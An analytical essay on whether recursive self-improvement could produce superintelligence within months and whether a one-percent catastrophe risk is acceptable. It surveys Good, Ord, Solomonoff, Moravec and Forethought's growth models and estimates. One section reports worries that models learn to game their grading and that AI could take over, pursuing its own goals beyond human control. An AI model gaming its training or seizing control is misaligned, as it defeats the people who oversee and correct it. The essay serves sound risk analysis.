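# Could superintelligence arrive within months, and is a one-percent risk of catastrophe too high?

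## The two claims and what their terms mean

In the autumn of 2026, several senior AI researchers said publicly that AI might soon cause a catastrophe. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

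The argument about such warnings involves two claims. The first is that AI able to do AI research could improve itself into superintelligence within months. The second is that even a one-percent chance of catastrophe from this is too high to accept. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, because the first is a forecast and the second is a judgement about which risks some people may impose on others. Both are also worded loosely enough that two people can agree to them and mean quite different things.

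### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people in practically every intellectual field. Writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), compares the machine with large organisations of people instead of with any one person. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, asks whether an AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year. A system could outdo every individual scientist and still fail that test, so two forecasters who agree about everything the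 machines will do may still give different dates for superintelligence.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense it has already begun, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists several start-ups pursuing it, including Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence.

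An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in AI ability, driven by recursive self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a test for an explosion that runs on software alone. The self-improvement must be strong enough to keep accelerating progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute (the processing power used to train, run and experiment with AI) stop growing. A company can therefore have recursive self-improvement without an explosion, and a report that AI now writes much of a laboratory's code is evidence only of recursive self-improvement.

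Takeoff is the interval between AI that can do all the work of AI research and superintelligence. The clock starts with AI research and not with AGI, because a system might master machine learning while it is still poor at, say, diplomacy. (Some writers do start the clock at AGI, Alexander among them, which is worth checking before comparing their numbers with anyone else's.)

### Good's argument

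The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument takes only a few lines, and they go into premises and a conclusion without much forcing:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
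3. Each machine that can design a better machine does so.

Conclusion: after the first ultraintelligent machine, ever better machines follow, and human intelligence is left far behind.

As Ord notes, Good only implies the third premise, that the process repeats. Chalmers explains how the series starts. People built the first machine, and it is better than people at building machines. It can therefore build a machine better than the best that people can build, and so better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

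The main problem with the argument is that it shows each machine could be better than the last without showing how much better or how soon. If the first redesign added 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the machines would improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in all. In Chalmers's version, which adds time limits, AI smarter than any human comes "soon after" human-level AI, and superintelligence comes "soon after" that. He defined "soon after" as "within decades". He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, but the cautious version doesn't support a claim about months. He also made an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to prevent the research. Good's own forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was wrong, but an error in timing doesn't refute the premises.

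Good's argument also differs from the one made by people who now invoke him. He started with a machine far better than anyone at everything intellectual, which is roughly what this debate means by superintelligence, and argued about what would come afterwards. The present claim starts the loop much earlier, with AI that is good at one activity, AI research, and relies on the loop to produce superintelligence. That is harder to defend in one respect, because a narrower machine has to start the improvement, but easier in another, because nobody has to explain separately where the first ultraintelligent machine comes from.

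### Months from when?

"Within months" has two meanings, and people switch between them. The first is that superintelligence may arrive within months of today. Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of it within a year if developers do not slow down. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that hugely transformative things may well happen "within months rather than years". The second is that takeoff would be short, with superintelligence arriving months after AI can do all AI research, whenever that is.

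PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, makes both claims within a few lines of each other. Its *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, from about 2024, describes a threshold at which AI does AI research better than Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. PauseAI argues that each round of improvement past that point might take weeks, because training the language model GPT-3 took 34 days. A round might even take minutes if the system found a way to improve without retraining. This is a claim about takeoff, whereas the group's call to act on the "small chance that we could be months away" makes a claim about the calendar. Superintelligence has not arrived in the more than two years since. That is only weak evidence against the calendar claim, because PauseAI called the chance small, and it is no evidence about how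 long takeoff would last.

Suppose that AI first becomes able to do all AI research in 2040, and that superintelligence follows five months later. Takeoff then takes only months, but anyone who said in December 2026 that superintelligence was months away was wrong by more than a decade. For the reverse case, suppose that a laboratory has secretly had a system able to do all AI research since January 2025, and that the system improves itself slowly and reaches superintelligence in March 2027. Superintelligence is then three months away in December 2026, but takeoff takes more than two years.

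Few people believe in the secret system. If they are right and AI cannot yet do all AI research, then superintelligence can arrive by next summer only if the whole takeoff happens between now and then. So a forecaster who expects superintelligence within months must also expect a short takeoff, but someone can expect a short takeoff without expecting it by any particular date. How much research AI does at the laboratories today bears mainly on the date, while how the feedback loop works bears mainly on the duration.

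### Why superintelligence might be dangerous

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its output scores better, rather than by writing its goals into it directly, and a system can score well while aiming at something they never intended. Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes Christiano's worry that training rewards high scores instead of actual help, and that models are learning to game the grading. People can notice when a chatbot does this and retrain it, but with a superintelligence they might not get the chance. In the Toronto lecture that Paul Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, Christiano describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would do about as well as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence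 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about this for many years, goes further. It argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like present methods. In early 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers relied on the objection that a machine has no wants and so cannot want to harm anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he counts his arguments from that period among the first that come to mind, to which people who have studied the subject have standard answers, though he remains too uncertain to press a conclusion of his own.

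### One percent of what?

Judging the second claim requires specifying three things, the first of which is the outcome. "Catastrophe" may mean that everyone dies, that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, or that AI helps somebody kill a great many people and humanity eventually recovers. Gowers counts only extinction. Christiano separates deaths from loss of control. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and that even if they did not, it would end human self-determination. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* collects people's estimates of "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, and warns that these people do not all use the same definition. One percent for extinction alone is a far graver estimate than one percent for all three outcomes combined. Here, "existential catastrophe"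 means extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, however many people they kill.

PauseAI notes that people often give risk figures without a time period, which makes them hard to compare. A one-percent chance every year adds up to about 9.6% over ten years, far more than a one-percent chance by 2100.

Finally, a risk figure may or may not assume that someone builds superintelligence. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* cites an average estimate among AI researchers of 14% for "very bad outcomes" such as extinction, once we build a superintelligent AI. A person who accepts that 14% but gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 should put the overall risk from it by 2030 at 0.7%, which is below one percent. With a 10% chance of arrival, the overall risk is 1.4%, which is above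 it. Someone deciding whether to build superintelligence needs the figure that assumes it is built, while someone deciding how much to worry about the next four years needs the overall risk.

### The argument in four premises

With those ambiguities in view, the whole case looks like this:

1. AI will soon be able to do AI research.
2. Once it can, the self-improvement loop would compress the rest of the way to superintelligence into months.
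3. The chance that this ends in an existential catastrophe is at least about one percent.
4. One percent is more than anyone may impose on everyone else.

Conclusion: developers should stop before AI reaches that point, or governments should stop them.

Premises 3 and 4 support much of the conclusion by themselves. If superintelligence carries a one-percent risk whenever it comes, and nobody may impose such a risk, then nobody may build it in 2027 or in 2070. The first two premises explain the urgency. A critic who shows that takeoff would last twenty years has therefore removed a reason to stop now, but has not yet justified building superintelligence later.

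PauseAI comes closest to making the argument in this form, and its supporters often add that no one would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion but does not rely on the one-percent figure, because it expects extinction. It is also much less definite about timing. It would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares also decline to name a date on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they say that it could take another ten years or that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

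Some people inside the laboratories support the argument, but their support is harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed him while leading a team at Anthropic. A researcher can evidently believe the odds are ten times those stated in the third premise and still work for a company that is trying to build superintelligence, so a high estimate alone does not show what someone thinks of the fourth premise. Christiano's proposal is also narrower than the argument's conclusion. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and that he concedes few share his view.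 Signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* does not show support for the whole case either, because its single sentence calls for treating extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability or date.

Opponents reject different premises. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds researchers divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, with many rejecting the notion. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the change would take months or decades. They cite two sceptical views. David Thorstad considers sustained explosive growth a strong assumption, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology", with effects on the scale of the internet that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern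 AI, disputes the third premise and rates the danger below that of an asteroid. Critics of the fourth think much higher risks are worth taking for what superintelligence could bring. Good would probably have agreed with them, at least in 1965. He began his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though he added that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations omit but Gizmodo includes.

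## The feedback loop: when improvement accelerates and when it fades

Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the last, and how long it takes to arrive. Most later attempts to fill that gap start from one equation. Let A be the quality of AI software on some numerical scale, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A is rising. Then:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k sets the general pace, and the exponent r describes the feedback, or how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 0, better AI doesn't change the speed. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

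When r equals 1, A grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. When r lies between 0 and 1, better AI still speeds up the work, but too little to keep the percentage growth up, so each doubling takes longer than the last. That is what it means for self-improvement to fade. Progress doesn't stop (at r = 0.5, A grows roughly with the square of time), but it falls further and further behind an exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Starting from A = 1, with k equal to 1 per year, the three cases look like this:

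| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes | 9.9 months | 8.3 months | 7.0 months |
| Second doubling takes | 14.1 months | 8.3 months | 5.0 months |
| Third doubling takes | 19.9 months | 8.3 months | 3.5 months |
| A after 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| A after 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| A after 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The infinite entry comes from adding up times. At speed k × A^r, a small climb dA takes a time of dA / (k × A^r). If r is above 1, the later steps go by so quickly that the whole climb from the starting value A₀ to infinity takes a finite time:

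t* = 1 / (k × (r − 1) × A₀^(r − 1))

With A₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year, t* is 2 years for r = 1.5, 5 years for r = 1.2 and 100 years for r = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked through these cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He noted that as the exponent falls towards 1, the date moves further into the future, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

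On a graph, A climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at t*. Mathematicians call the point where A becomes infinite a singularity, but Genewein and colleagues point out that people now use "the Singularity" for any very fast takeoff, including ones with no asymptote. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models thinks A will really become infinite. The usual view is that the curve might fit a large part of the climb and then stop fitting. World population stopped following a curve of this kind. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of population data, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

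### Where the exponent comes from

So far r is just a number somebody picked. The usual way to derive it is from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, long before anyone applied it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is each one's productivity. In Jones's original setting, A was the technology of a whole economy.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only 1.74 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If β is 0.6, then each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same team can achieve falls by about a third.

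With a fixed team, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress fades. Jones's explanation for why technology nevertheless kept growing exponentially was that the population kept growing too. AI offers another supply of researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A now measure its efficiency, the amount of research work that a unit of compute can do. The workforce is then compute times efficiency, L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

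dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the equation from the start of the section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which raises output by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder by a factor of 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if it is smaller. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, r is 1.2, the case in which A reaches infinity in five years. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and A never reaches infinity.

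That is a very small difference for the future to depend on, and the derivation assumes a good deal. It includes no human researchers, so it applies only after AI has taken over all of the research. It also ignores any need for more compute to run experiments, which could slow the loop however many AI researchers there are.

Here r always means the exponent, but two papers use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the "returns to software R&D". They are *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is above 1 exactly when the exponent is above 1, but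 the two are different numbers. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is only 1.2. The formula for t* uses the exponent. The difference is easy to miss in Chan and colleagues' paper because their central estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, happen to put both numbers at about 1.39.

### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

In all the cases so far, growth that is faster than exponential also reaches infinity at a finite time. Ord shows that this happens because the feedback is written as a power of A. If we replace A^r with a general function, so that dA/dt = f(A), growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite time.

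Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, eventually passes every fixed level. An asymptote needs more than that. The time for each small climb is dA/f(A), and these times, added up all the way to infinity, must come to a finite total. (In both cases f(A) must also stay above zero, or the climb stalls.)

If A grows at a rate of A × log(A), its growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Its percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises slowly but without limit, so A follows a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord suggests this might happen in a population of AI researchers who learn a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Moravec had already found that the range of functions with this behavior is narrow. A factor of 1 + log(x) gives a double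 exponential, but squaring that factor brings the singularity back.

Growth of this intermediate kind becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each improvement takes. Without that, Ord says, it would be a curiosity.

### Generation time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain in A immediately went back into research. Real improvement comes in steps, because developers must design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Nobody hears the steps, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. The steps in AI development can last months or years, which is too long to ignore.

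Generation time is the time it takes to go once around the loop. If it is constant, A cannot reach infinity by any date, however strong the feedback, because the loop completes only finitely many times before then and each pass adds a finite amount. For example, in the continuous model with f(A) = A² and k = 1 per year, A starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one year. If A instead increases by A² in a single step each year, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442, which is another double exponential.

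An asymptote therefore requires the steps themselves to get shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. A has a singularity if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it is what lets infinitely many steps fit into a finite time.
- The gains in A add up to more than any finite amount. This is the boundlessness condition.

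If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays bounded however many rounds take place. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level by then.

An endless series of generations can fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is 2 years. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, though very slowly.

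Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other, as two loops from Ord show. The first never reaches a singularity, even though every round multiplies A by 2^A, because its generation times shrink only as 1/n, where n is the number of the round. The second does reach one, even though round n adds only 1/n to A, because its generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

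Putting years on these loops shows how little that distinction can matter in practice. If both start from A = 1 and their first rounds take one year, the loop without a singularity reaches A = 2 after one year, 8 after 18 months and 2,048 after 22 months. After 25 months, A has 620 digits. The loop with a singularity takes about nine and a half years to add 10 to A, and reaches infinity only after a century. So a takeoff can be frightening without an asymptote, and an asymptote doesn't guarantee a quick takeoff. Ord's theorem does show that a forecaster who derives an explosion date from the continuous equation has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that generation time goes to zero.

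Li and colleagues reach a compatible result using the same research equation as Chan and colleagues, but with a fixed delay before an improvement becomes part of the workforce. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, though growth still becomes extremely fast. With a delay of three months and a λ/β ratio of about 1.39, the number of times A has doubled eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

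People who track AI progress usually report doubling times, which Ord warns against treating as a substitute for generation times. A doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves. If each round takes a year but achieves far more than the one before, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year, and there is still no asymptote. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

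### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The oldest model of the loop comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, and builds on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys. In Ord's simplified version, AIs take over the research that keeps Moore's law going. They run on the computers they improve, so each time the computers double in speed, the AIs do too. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and the whole infinite series of doublings ends after 4 years.

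If no doubling can take less than three months, because people still have to make and install the chips, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 45 months in all. Every later doubling also takes three months, so computers become sixteen times as fast each year indefinitely, instead of approaching infinite speed at a fixed date.

| Speed relative to the start | No feedback | Feedback, no minimum | Feedback, three-month minimum |
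|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 96 months | 45 months | 45 months |
| About 1,000 times | 240 months | just under 48 months | 63 months |
| About 1,000,000 times | 480 months | just under 48 months | 93 months |

The minimum generation time greatly slows the later stages. After the 45-month mark, reaching the last million-fold multiple takes almost four more years with the minimum, compared with less than three months without it. Even with the minimum, progress is still far quicker than doubling every two years. A sceptic who shows that generation time has a minimum has therefore refuted the asymptote, but has not shown that progress would be slow.

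Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) used different numbers and a more careful model. He took four years as the normal doubling time, falling to two once the artificial research community had grown as large as the human one. The growth of that community depended on how much people spent on it. If a year's spending, at the starting price, could buy machines equal to all the world's computer scientists, his equations reached infinity in four to five years. At a tenth of that spending it took about eleven years, and at a hundredth more than twenty-one. A hundredfold cut in spending lengthened the wait less than fivefold because falling prices made up for much of the cut. Solomonoff guessed that the starting point would come roughly forty years after he wrote, in about 2025. He didn't take the infinity literally either, and read it as a sign that the equations break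 down. He expected only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold over the eleven years of the middle case.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how much of this depends on the rapid growth in computer speed under Moore's law. He let computers produce knowledge at a rate that depends on their speed, then weakened the effect of knowledge on speed. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, the singularity returns, which surprised him. He thought the square might arise because knowledge would increase both the power of each computer and the number of computers. The same threshold appears if one counts generations. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the original and builds its successor in 1/n of the time, the total time grows without limit.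 If it is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take only about 1.6 times as long as the first.

### Floors and ceilings

Ord thinks generation time very likely has a lower limit. The loops that might feed self-improvement run at very different speeds. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, designing a better training run takes months, and an AI can rewrite the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds. But the fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold without changing the model will probably find some gains and then run out of them.

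If each round multiplies A by a fixed factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. At first, A grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than at first. Finally, A levels off as it approaches some ceiling. The example with a three-month minimum covers the second and third phases, with the change between them at 45 months. In Li and colleagues' model, however, growth keeps accelerating even though the delay is fixed, because each delay period multiplies A by more than the one before.

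The usual equation for levelling off subtracts a small term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling on A. When A is at 1% of K, the extra term removes 1% of the growth, too little to notice. At half of K it removes half the growth, and at K it removes all of it. The same kind of term can also slow growth that is faster than exponential.

Ord lists several possible ceilings on this process, at very different heights. The highest is perfect reasoning, though even a perfect reasoner would need to do experiments and could not predict chaotic events. The next is what anyone could achieve with the energy of one star. Lower ceilings include the best possible silicon chips, the best possible neural network, and gaps in the training data, such as skills that nobody writes down. The starting AI might also have some flaw that stops the process before any of these. The claim about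 takeoff depends on whether the lowest ceiling is above or below superintelligence, but discussions of intelligence explosions often consider only the highest and assume something close to omniscience at the end. If the lowest ceiling is below superintelligence, the loop could accelerate exactly as the equations describe and still stop before reaching it. Chan and colleagues agree that the λ/β ratio must eventually drop below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

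### What does A measure?

In the derivation from Jones's model, A stands for efficiency. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast, but doesn't make them any smarter. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

He also thinks the efficiency model gives something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive. That seems right about speed, but whether numbers alone would add up to superintelligence depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with large organisations of people, and a hundred million tireless researchers of ordinary ability might well outdo any of those. Chalmers meant something as far beyond the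 best human mind as that mind is beyond a mouse's, which such researchers might never produce.

Chan and colleagues also try to cover gains in ability, by assuming that these gains increase the effective number of researchers proportionally. They call the assumption "potentially questionable", and it could be wrong in either direction. One genius may achieve what no number of mediocre researchers could, in which case the feedback is stronger than the equation allows. But Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, that an AI can become better at its tasks without becoming better at producing further improvements. A model that gets better at law or customer service adds nothing to the loop. If research ability rises more slowly than A does, the feedback is weaker than the equation allows.

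Ord also cautions that the shape of a curve depends on the scale. A chess player's Elo rating, for example, is essentially the logarithm of the player's strength. Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year. Its progress is a straight line on the Elo scale, but it is exponential when measured by the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, which rise by 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct, so whether AI ability is growing exponentially may have no answer until somebody chooses a scale, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence.

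An asymptote remains if A is replaced by its logarithm, which also goes to infinity, but it disappears on a scale with a maximum value. For example, a system that completes an average of 100 tasks between mistakes is right about 99% of the time, and one that completes 1,000 is right about 99.9% of the time. If that average goes to infinity, the system is right every time, which is not impossible. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves somewhat like this average. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but such a system might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea.

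### How many months?

Ord concludes that local measurements of AI progress can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because whether growth has an asymptote depends on the entire curve, including the part that hasn't happened. Suppose that some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is faster than exponential, but if growth rates kept rising in the same way, there would never be an asymptote. Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion.

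Moravec's 1999 equations show how late the signs of acceleration might appear. In the version he thought most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. If computing speed initially doubles every two years, it is about 5% above the ordinary exponential trend almost nine years before the singularity. With just under three years to go, computing speed is 58% above the trend, which a sceptic could still attribute to a few years of unusually fast progress.

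Even someone who knew all the parameters could not predict the exact date. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with improvements that arrive at random, more often as A rises. If each improvement doubles A, the exponent is 1.39, and the average wait for the next improvement is six months, then A reaches infinity after about 25 months on average, with a one-in-twenty chance of taking less than 13 months and the same chance of taking more than 43. The range shrinks only in proportion to the time left. When the average wait has fallen to one month, the corresponding range is still two to seven months.

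The equations don't determine how long takeoff lasts. With r = 1.5 and A₀ = 1, A reaches infinity after two years if k is 1 per year, two months if k is 1 per month, and two decades if k is 1 per decade, and the curve has the same shape each time. A forecast of "months" therefore needs a separate estimate of k, and of how far A must rise to get from AI that can do all AI research to superintelligence. PauseAI's point about the 34 days it took to train GPT-3 is best read as a guess at how long each round of improvement takes. If superintelligence is three such rounds away, takeoff lasts about three and a half months, and if it is thirty rounds away, it lasts nearly three years.

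A takeoff of months does not require acceleration either. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old speed. If people working without AI would need five years to get from the first fully automated AI researcher to superintelligence, a steady tenfold speed-up would cut that to six months.

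## How long the climb could take: estimates and limits on speed

To forecast how many months the climb would take, a forecaster has to estimate how fast research moves once AI does all of it, whether it then speeds up or slows down, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that research might well keep speeding up. That August, Davidson and Houlden added estimates of the starting speed and the limit, then ran simulations, drawing the values for each run from ranges they considered plausible.

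### Forethought's estimates

They start counting when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. They hold compute fixed from then on and measure the result in years of AI progress at the recent pace. They assume that software and compute each supplied half of that progress, so three years of AI progress without more compute requires six years' worth of software progress at the recent pace.

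| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of AI progress is roughly the gap between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden call the whole estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

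Nobody has measured the starting speed. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, the average was 14. Davidson and Houlden converted these averages into speed-ups of 10 and 28 times for software alone. They settled on a lower middle value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

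Research then accelerates only if the returns ratio, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort, is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start with a measured value and adjust it five times:

| Step | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision research done by people | 1.4 | Historical data |
| Better software makes AI abler as well as cheaper | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
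| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| No larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 | Two conflicting measurements of past progress |
| The easier improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 | Extrapolation from a guessed limit |

The final value is barely above the threshold, and only because of the doubling in the second row. Without that doubling, the ratio is already below 0.9 before the last step. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% probability of acceleration. The historical data also come from years when researchers and compute increased together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns outside such steady conditions as an open problem.

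The limit on software is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations in 30 years of learning, and suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching human efficiency would then cut the calculations needed ten-thousandfold. They also argue that the brain is far from the best possible learner. It takes in very little data for its size, and evolution leaves old mistakes uncorrected, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near its start. Their guesses at each shortfall add up to room for 6 to 16 years of progress.

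### From nine months to six years

Davidson and Houlden publish their formula, so it is easy to see what one input does. If ρ is the returns ratio, each doubling of software takes this many times as long as the doubling before it:

2^(p × (1/ρ − 1))

Here p measures how much the pace increases when more researchers work in parallel, and its middle value is 0.3. By their estimate, software has recently doubled about every three months, so with a starting speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes 11 days.

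Davidson roughly estimates that six years of progress separate the starting point from an AI researcher that beats the best human one by twice the margin by which the best beats the median. At four software doublings a year, with software doing all the work, that is 48 doublings. Leaving out the limit on software and changing only the returns ratio gives these times:

| Returns ratio | Time for 48 doublings |
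|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.7 months |
| 1.2 | 8.9 months |
| 1.0 | 18 months |
| 0.8 | 6.5 years |
| 0.4 | about 270,000 years |

The last figure means that software improvement stalls and further progress has to come from more compute. Changing 1.2 to 0.8 turns nine months into six and a half years, yet that change is smaller than several of the adjustments that produced the 1.2.

Cutting the starting speed-up from 8 to 2 makes every climb four times as long, so one of 8.9 months would take about three years. A limit would also slow progress. If it lies 100 doublings above the start and the ratio falls steadily from 1.2 to zero on the way there, the 8.9-month climb takes about 20 months.

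Davidson's later paper with Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), goes beyond software to cover feedback loops across a network of research fields. For instance, better AI can help people design better chips, which then help produce better AI. A software-only estimate leaves this out, so it may understate the speed of progress over several years, though the omission matters less over a few months.

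### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, used a different method. Its forecasters named a series of milestones, estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each to the next without AI, and divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. Davidson and Houlden report that the median forecast was eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, then five more to superintelligence in every field. They put the chance of a faster intelligence explosion at about 20%.

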